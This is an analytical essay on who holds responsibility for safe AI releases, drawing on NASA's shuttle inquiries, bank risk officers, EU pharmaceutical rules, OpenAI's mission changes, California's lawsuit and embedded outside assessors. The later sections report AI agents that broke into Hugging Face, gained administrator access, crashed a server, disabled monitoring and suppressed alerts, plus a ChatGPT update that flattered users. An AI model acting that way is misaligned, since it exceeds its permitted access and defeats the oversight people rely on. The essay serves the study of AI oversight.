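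### NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers.

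The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, called one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference where engineers and managers argued about the launch. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the number of safety and quality staff had fallen while the number of flights rose. The chief engineer at NASA headquarters had a staff of 20, but only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. Some safety offices reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check.

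Engineers close to the product had found the danger and reported it, as supporters of shared responsibility would expect. The failure came when managers who wanted to launch decided how to respond. A safety representative on the call might have supported the engineers, though one who worked for those managers might have kept quiet. The commission therefore recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority over safety throughout the agency.

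NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. Insulating foam had hit its wing during launch, and managers had not obtained the images of the damage that engineers wanted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the agency's programmes and centres for money. It also found that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases is likewise meant to require proof of safety.

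The board wanted an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal, analyse hazards and check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

The reason for this separation was that the shuttle's managers were responsible for safety, budget and launch dates at once. NASA was trying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. If managers had treated the foam as a serious defect, they would have had to stop flying until engineers fixed it. They could keep to the schedule by accepting it as a familiar maintenance problem. Foam had come off on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and each safe landing made it easier to accept.

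Waivers get less attention than vetoes, but they may matter just as much at an AI company. For example, a team that wanted to skip OpenAI's mandatory monitoring of training runs would need a waiver. If the executive who grants waivers is also responsible for finishing the model on time, the rule may weaken a little with every urgent request. An officer who isn't responsible for the deadline would have less reason to agree.

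These inquiries provide detailed evidence about how safety staff lose influence, but they cover only two disasters. Investigators who know a shuttle was lost can easily find warnings that managers should have taken more seriously, and they have less reason to examine similar warnings before flights that landed safely. Between the accidents, NASA flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle, under much the same arrangements that the Columbia board criticised.

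The shuttle's later record cannot show whether the reforms worked either. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 missions and none in the 22 after Columbia. If the risk per mission had not changed, the chance of 22 safe missions in a row would still have been about 68%. A frontier developer makes far fewer than 22 major releases a year, so a year without a disaster would be very weak evidence that a new head of safety had reduced the risk.

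### Diversity programmes with and without an owner

Some of the best evidence that ownership matters comes from research on workplace diversity programmes, which have no direct connection to safety. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They asked employers when they had started various programmes, then checked the workforce reports that employers file with the government to see whether more women and Black people became managers.

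Diversity programmes that made somebody responsible for results worked best. After an employer set up a diversity committee or task force, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19%. The odds rose by 27% for Black women and 12% for Black men. Appointing full-time diversity staff raised the odds by 11% for white women, 13% for Black women and 14% for Black men. Training managers to recognise their biases had little effect by itself, but it worked better at employers that had also made someone responsible for results.

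The result is encouraging for supporters of a dedicated owner, but task forces achieved better results for women than full-time staff did. A task force usually consists of managers from several departments who have other jobs. An AI company could form a similar group from its research, product and security teams and make it answerable for a specific result.

Employers choose their own programmes, so those that appoint diversity staff may simply be more serious about diversity. The researchers reduced this problem by following the same workplaces over many years, but an employer's attitude can change at the same time as its programmes. They also relied on employers to remember when each programme began.

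Dobbin co-wrote both this study and the one on risky derivatives, in which assigned responsibility seemed to do harm. The outcomes in the two studies differ in how easily an outsider can see them. If an employer has few women in management, its own statistics will show it, and a diversity manager has little to gain from making the numbers worse. A bank's risk officer could present dangerous trades as good management for years before the losses appeared. A head of AI safety is closer to the risk officer's position, because a dangerous model may seem successful until somebody misuses it.

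### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

The European Union's Directive 2001/83/EC requires every authorised manufacturer of medicines to have at least one Qualified Person continuously available. Nobody can put a batch on the market until this person has certified it. Few AI companies have described policies that give a named employee this kind of power over releases.

The Qualified Person must make sure that the manufacturer made and checked the batch according to the law and the product's marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell it. A batch from outside the EU normally needs a full set of laboratory tests in a member country. The Qualified Person records each certification in a register, which inspectors must be able to read for at least five years. Colleagues can do the tests and prepare the documents, but they cannot certify the batch on the Qualified Person's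 behalf.

The Qualified Person must have a university education in a relevant subject, such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and practical experience of testing medicines, so a manager can't appoint a colleague just for being loyal. Governments must enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend someone who is under investigation for neglecting those duties. National law determines whether the Qualified Person can also face fines or prosecution.

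This arrangement deals with several weaknesses of a safety officer who can only advise. The manufacturer pays the Qualified Person and could replace one who is inconvenient, but the successor would have the same legal duty and face the same risk to their career. The excuses Thompson described would also be hard to use, since the register shows who approved the batch and when. The directive is a set of rules, however, and does not estimate how many faulty batches the role has stopped.

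The comparison with AI is also limited, because a Qualified Person checks that each batch of a medicine matches what the regulator approved, for instance that each tablet contains between 95% and 105% of the stated dose. The regulator has already reviewed clinical trials and decided that the medicine is safe enough to sell. OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-6 Astra was more like the regulator's decision than like the approval of a batch.

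Updates to an existing model are a closer match, but certification is only as good as the tests it requires. If OpenAI had employed such a person in April 2025, that person would probably have signed off on the sycophantic update, because none of the required tests covered sycophancy. The role would help more with clear requirements, such as whether monitoring was running and whether testers had examined the final version of a model. A named person could check those today, before scientists agree on how to measure every danger.

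### What carries over to AI companies

The evidence supports different parts of the case for dedicated roles.

| What the evidence favours | Where it comes from | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Making someone responsible | The study of diversity programmes | Large sample over three decades, but a distant subject |
| Power and an independent reporting line | Ellul and Yerramilli; Aebi and colleagues; both NASA inquiries | Several methods agree, but cautious organisations may choose these arrangements |
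| Little benefit from a required title | Balasubramanyan and colleagues; Stulz and colleagues | The best test of cause and effect, but of a weak form of the role |
| A role that does harm | Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Plausible mechanisms, but banks may have planned the trading first |

Authority and independence have the broadest support, and David Robinson's account of his job at OpenAI also fits this finding. However, the evidence for them is also the most affected by selection, because organisations that are already careful tend to choose such structures.

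Banks and medicine makers have better-established ways to measure risk than most AI developers. A bank has decades of records on how often borrowers default, so its risk officer can argue from numbers that the chief executive already accepts. A medicine maker has tests that chemists agree on. When a head of AI safety says that a model is too dangerous, the evidence may be a new test that nobody has validated, and an executive who wants to launch can reasonably question it. Formal authority might matter more in AI because evidence alone is less likely to settle the argument. But an officer who uses that authority on weak evidence will also block more models that were safe.

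Regulators also support these officers. A bank's risk officer can tell colleagues that an examiner will ask about a loan, and a Qualified Person can refuse to sign because the law forbids it. If an AI company copied the job without regulatory support, its officer would depend much more on the chief executive's goodwill.

Banks and AI developers also differ in who bears the losses. When a bank takes a foolish risk, its shareholders usually lose money, and the studies measured those losses. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people with no stake in the developer. A board that answers to shareholders would have some financial reason to listen to a bank's risk officer, but might have much less reason to listen to a head of AI safety, even if the two had the same reporting line.

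## Mission statements and release practice

A safety officer who reports to the board depends on what the directors want. Several frontier developers claim a purpose other than profit, and OpenAI's is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". If directors have to act on such a mission, the safety officer can appeal to it rather than rely only on the chief executive's goodwill.

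### How OpenAI's wording changed

An American charity must describe its mission in its annual tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the mission statements from OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
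| 2018 | Removed the promise to share its plans |
| 2021 | Made building general-purpose AI its own mission, with a goal to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut the text to one sentence, without safety or the phrase about financial return |

OpenAI's mission statement included the word "safely" only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although Fortune (2026) reported that the word was in every filing before OpenAI removed it. OpenAI had mentioned safety in other words since 2016, so the 2024 return was the first in which its mission left the subject out entirely.

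OpenAI had already used the short mission statement in its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, and Clark (2018), then the company's strategy and communications director, gave Congress nearly the same version that April. For years OpenAI used the short version with the public and a longer one with the tax authorities, before dropping the longer one.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed the change and called it a significant shift in an article that Mint republished as *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The timing partly supports him. Sam Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI agreed the terms of a restructuring that made it easier for investors to profit. However, further down the same form, OpenAI still referred to building AI that "safely benefits humanity", which suggests that the company had not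 set out to erase the idea.

The other deletion, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", may be more revealing, because a company about to sell ordinary shares can't easily make that claim, though it can still claim to care about safety.

### The legal weight of each text

Willison points out that tax authorities can use the mission in a charity's tax return to judge whether the charity still deserves its exemption. This is a clumsy way to influence a release, since losing an exemption would not delay any model. Tax forms also contain little information about products. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that people focus on whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose, but that whether the product itself serves humanity is equally important.

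The mission statement with the most legal force is in the OpenAI nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created it. The nonprofit's directors have a duty to further that mission, and OpenAI agreed that the restructuring would leave that mission unchanged. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology".

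In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the attorneys general of Delaware and California told OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). OpenAI deleted a word from a tax return two months later, but that probably did not release it from any obligation.

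In their letter, the attorneys general also applied OpenAI's mission to ChatGPT. The mission's wording leaves open whether it covers chatbots, because it is about artificial general intelligence and a lawyer could argue that a chatbot falls short of OpenAI's definition.

### When a mission can affect a release

A mission statement can change a release only if it rules out something the company might otherwise do, someone is responsible for applying it, and someone else can enforce it when that person fails.

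The phrase "benefits all of humanity" rules out very little. Both sides of a debate over launching GPT-6 Astra could cite it, with supporters saying that the model would help defenders find flaws in their software and opponents saying that it would help attackers find the same flaws. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman described their core belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They called this belief the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

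The Charter makes one much more specific promise, which is that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Keeping the promise would rule out launching a rival system. But someone would have to decide that the other project was close enough and careful enough. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, says OpenAI has given little public indication of how it now regards the promise.

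Other developers' missions have similar problems. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. "Responsibly" at least implies a standard of conduct, although neither statement defines it. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. It is hard to think of a release this goal would exclude, because a dangerous model might still be useful for physics research.

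The companies differ more in who applies the mission. In 2023 Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no shares in the company who would gain the power to elect a majority of its directors. Because the directors oversee the chief executive, the trustees could affect many launches indirectly, but they don't decide on individual models. As Anthropic first described the trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Google DeepMind, which belongs to the ordinary listed company Alphabet, has no comparable body to protect its mission.

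### OpenAI's Mission Alignment team

OpenAI once had a mission alignment team, whose purpose, according to Platformer, was to promote the company's mission. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it, the same day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure. By February 2026 OpenAI had closed the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist. He left the company that July.

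There is no sign that the team took part in any release decision. Platformer's report mentions no such role. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025 while the team existed, does not include it among those who assess, approve or oversee a launch. Members may have advised colleagues informally, and Achiam was senior enough for people to listen to him.

That same month, OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. A team responsible for checking launches against the mission would have had good reason to object to a chatbot that encouraged people to act on impulse. Either nobody consulted this team, it missed the problem, or its objections had no effect. Closing it therefore seems unlikely to have removed a check on releases, though OpenAI did lose a team of seven whose job was to keep colleagues thinking about the purpose of their work.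 The effect of that loss is much harder to observe.

### The undertakings of October 2025

The restructuring gave the mission more force than the team ever did. OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's control over the business, but kept that control under pressure from the two attorneys general. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider the interests of society as well as those of its shareholders.

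This legal status is fairly weak by itself. The company must publish an annual report on its benefits, but its board decides how to weigh the competing interests and which harms to report, as Ebrahim explains. A board could approve a risky launch after considering the public only briefly.

OpenAI made considerably stricter promises to the attorneys general in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

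Suppose a three-week delay would cost OpenAI $200 million, and testers think the extra time might reveal a way to misuse the model against hospitals. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors may not weigh the $200 million against the danger. The rule still allows them to launch for other reasons, however. A director could argue that the money would pay for computing power, which would make AI cheaper and so benefit humanity. Altman made a similar argument in public when he justified OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power by the principle of "universal prosperity", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*. Directors could thus restate a commercial reason as a charitable one, and outsiders would have great difficulty telling the two apart.

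OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what counts as a safety or security issue. Protection against biological weapons clearly does. Advertising in ChatGPT, which led Zoë Hitzig to resign, probably doesn't, so the directors could consider the income from it. The update that made ChatGPT more flattering falls somewhere between the two.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is mainly responsible for applying the rule. Under the undertakings, it can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This is clearer than the *Preparedness Framework*, which left doubt about whether the committee could act without the full board. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.

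Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to models. He said its questions or requests for data before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions, and he reported no resistance from the company. His testimony is the best evidence that people with a duty to the mission have changed when OpenAI releases its models. Kolter was describing his own committee, though he did so in court. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so they can't judge whether it prevented anything serious.

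### Directors without staff

Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to check, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second separate director. Two directors appointed in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties don't prove that the directors favour launches, but on safety questions they have to set aside interests they are expected to pursue on other matters.

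The second handicap is a lack of help with oversight. A committee of part-time directors needs other people to tell it about problems. OpenAI must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Not For Private Gain found that the nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but found no public evidence that it employed anyone to help oversee the company. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's oversight duties.

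Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI employees appear to have treated safety decisions of the kind the undertakings cover as routine technical judgements. On 27 June 2026, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed such tests three days later. The rule against considering shareholders' interests binds directors, so it can't improve a decision that never reaches them. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of these events before the break-in.

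The Mission Alignment team had seven employees but no apparent power over a launch. The committee, which does have that power, would also have staff if it hired a few people of its own.

### Who can enforce the mission

Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in that state, and a court in San Francisco will settle disputes under the memorandum. Only California's attorney general and OpenAI are parties to it, so a customer or former employee who believed a launch violated it would probably have to persuade the state to act.

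The attorney general gets regular information, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the office twice a year and senior company staff four times a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, and must pay for the experts who review the change. OpenAI doesn't have to give such notice before releasing a new model, so although the state could challenge a change to the mission in advance, it would normally learn of a reckless release at the same time as the public.

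OpenAI also promised to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by early September 2026, although the first year was not yet over. A report that covered only grants and scientific discoveries would satisfy the wording of this promise but reveal nothing about releases. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in the report when the committee had delayed a model and what resources the committee had.

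### Promises compared with conduct

The campaigners checked 20 commitments against the public record. They rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because they had seen no sign of a breach. They judged one commitment partly met, three possibly broken and one uncertain. The other two were not yet due, and Christiano's appointment has since settled one of them.

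| Rating in September 2026 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; published Charter; committee able to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorney general; training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; independent directors |
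| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Board committees; annual report; second separate director |

An outsider can check the first row by reading a website or a court transcript. The three promises in doubt are among the most important for a release, and checking them would require knowing what directors thought, whom they relied on and what help they had. The campaigners have been critical of OpenAI throughout, but they gave it credit for Kolter's delays, which suggests their assessment was not purely hostile. Their case that directors broke the mission-only rule rests largely on the fact that incidents happened, but a board could follow the rule perfectly and still make a bad decision or never hear about the problem.

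Companies have also made promises that nobody can enforce. By mid-April 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, though many people considered it the most capable model available. According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that this broke commitments Google had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. OpenAI had made a similar promise in Seoul, but in April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. It had earlier released its research tool, Deep Research, weeks before publishing the safety report, in which it called the product a frontier model.

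Google simply failed to publish on time. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 may have been reasonable, but it shows how a company can keep a promise by deciding what the promise covers. The same could happen with the phrase "safety and security issues" in the 2025 undertakings, although an attorney general could challenge that interpretation in court.

### Iterative deployment as a reading of the mission

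OpenAI considers its frequent launches consistent with its mission. Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) presents iterative deployment as part of making society resilient. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιεύει νέο πλαίσιο αρχών για την AGI* (2026) reports that if people receive AI in steps, they can adapt to each level of capability before the next arrives. Schools can change their exams, software companies can repair flaws, and governments can write rules for a technology they have seen. If a company kept its models secret until they were far more powerful, everyone would have to adjust at once.

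Another argument for release is about power. Altman wrote that control over superintelligence would either be concentrated in a few companies or spread among people, and that OpenAI wanted it spread. On this view, there is a moral objection to withholding a model, because the company keeps for itself an ability it could have shared. The Decoder pointed out that he left out another possibility, a market with many competing providers. OpenAI can give everyone access to its models and still control them.

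Altman traced the strategy to GPT-2, an early text generator. In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the model's weights because it feared misuse, and he now thinks those fears were exaggerated. The episode is evidence that caution can be mistaken, but it is much weaker evidence about models as capable as Astra. A company that learned mainly from a false alarm could become too careless about real risks.

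Gradual release works best when the harm from each step is small, visible and reversible. The harm from the flattering update came close to meeting these conditions. The Hugging Face break-in was different because it happened during testing, so gradual release to customers could not have given warning of it. David Robinson objected that trial and error becomes too dangerous as models improve.

Society also needs enough time between steps. Suppose software companies need four months to repair the flaws that each new model can find, and a more capable model arrives every three months. They fall another month behind with every release, however careful each launch is. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, cited a much faster pace of training as his reason for reorganising the safety teams, so this part of the argument may be getting weaker.

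Altman accepted some of these limits. He described iterative deployment as only one part of safety, alongside secure systems and research on making models follow human intentions. He also wrote that OpenAI might sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve problems before going further, and that making society more resilient might require giving users less freedom.

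## Legal duties and independent assessors

A chief executive who appoints a head of safety can also abolish the post, unless the law requires it. The European Union, for example, requires medicine makers to have a Qualified Person. The main rules for frontier AI don't require a comparable post. Some call for developers to assign responsibility for safety, while others only call for them to explain how they manage it.

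### Naming someone or describing a process

The EU comes closest to requiring a dedicated role for responsible release. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the severe risks those models pose. Companies can show that they are doing so by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

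In that chapter, companies commit to defining who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organisation. They must assign people to own each risk, to monitor how the owners manage it, and to provide assurance that the process works, and the board or a similar body must oversee all of them. This is close to Schuett's three lines of defence. One accepted way to comply is to give the monitoring job to a senior executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. OpenAI put one vice president in charge of both research and safety in July 2026, so it would need a different executive to comply this way.

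Signatories also commit to giving enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. Such a commitment might have helped Jan Leike's team at OpenAI get the computing power it was promised.

California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe a process. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, how it uses outside assessors, and what internal governance it has to ensure that this happens. The law does not require the company to appoint a safety officer, set a budget or commission an audit. A company whose research teams share the work and whose chief executive decides would comply on this point by saying so. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

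SB 53 does depend on people's jobs in one respect, because its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A head of preparedness clearly qualifies. An engineer who tests for dangers alongside other work, at a company where safety is everyone's job, might have to argue that they qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still help. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not guarantee anonymity.

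New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, so the final act will probably do less to create such roles than its sponsors first intended.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but much weaker. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models, "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and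 have an independent board committee receive reports from all of them.

| Rules | Assigned responsibility | Resources | Audit or outside assessment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, at every level of the company | Enough staff, money, information and computing power | Internal assurance, and outside testing with some exceptions | Voluntary; the EU has been able to enforce the law behind it since August 2026 |
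| California's SB 53 | Describe internal governance | No minimum | Describe any use of outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
| White House Accord | An internal team and a board committee | "Empower" the team | An independent auditor or evaluator | Signed; voluntary |

The Accord is only one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

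The promise is still notable for xAI because seven months earlier Elon Musk had dismissed the idea of a dedicated safety team. But "empower" could mean anything from a larger budget to a veto. A team could check that every monitor was running and still have no say in whether the company launched the model. The banking evidence also justifies modest expectations, since banks that had to create risk committees and appoint risk officers did not clearly become safer.

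### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about it. He called the July attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

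Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reported. The number comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. A company that looks harder for such incidents will find more of them, so the count can't show that OpenAI is more careless than a rival that has reported fewer.

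The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta cited the company's own report in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company, the penalties would total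 $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more than the penalties.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

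Bonta's statement about culture resembles what David Robinson and Jan Leike wrote when they left, but the state can win without proving it. The two claims concern what OpenAI did and what it told people, and neither requires the state to show that the company should have assigned anyone a particular job. But if the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal records and question staff under oath, outsiders may still learn who decided that the model needed no monitoring and whether anyone objected.

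### What OpenAI's four assessors may do

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access to a developer's internal models, records or staff. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

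Sam Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says included giving a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. OpenAI announced the first four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, so the Accord may have had some effect even though it is voluntary.

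| Assessor | What it may examine | Whom it may speak to | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's description of the task mentions no contacts | Findings, after redactions |
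| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers who can provide context | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its work | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo has assigned the most people, with six staff working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will look at training, safety tests and how models behave when employees use them. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, UA.News reported in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

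The rules on conversations are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over evidence that is never written down.

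Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that only OpenAI employees use. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI.

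Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn what it found about an unreleased model like the one that broke into Hugging Face. The complete report, including those findings, goes to the Safety and Security Committee, so even a six-week study gives the OpenAI directors on it information that management hasn't filtered.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a further study of monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

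Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. The company studies the computations inside models and will use its methods to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. It could make the models safer, but a company that helps build the safeguards is badly placed to judge them.

These terms give outsiders more than they had in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers needed its approval to publish results from tests of unreleased models.

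### Objections to the agreements

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee may therefore say nothing, especially after the dismissal of three safety researchers in October.

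Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Reports and test scores mostly record what a company has decided to measure, while messages can reveal a doubt that nobody followed up, such as the one staff had about AI agents shortly before the Hugging Face break-in.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI's power to approve members of the assessors' teams and choose their contacts. Some vetting is reasonable, since the assessors will handle models that a foreign government might want to steal. Choosing the contacts is harder to defend, because a company could keep assessors away from its most critical employees without refusing a request for data.

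thezvi pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor with that task could ask whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the results before a launch, what it recommended and whether the chief executive agreed. These are the facts missing from most of the release decisions that outsiders have tried to reconstruct. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second study in early 2027, which would include how test results influence release decisions.

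Two of the dismissed researchers said that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Both have reason to resent OpenAI, but they also saw how it dealt with assessors.

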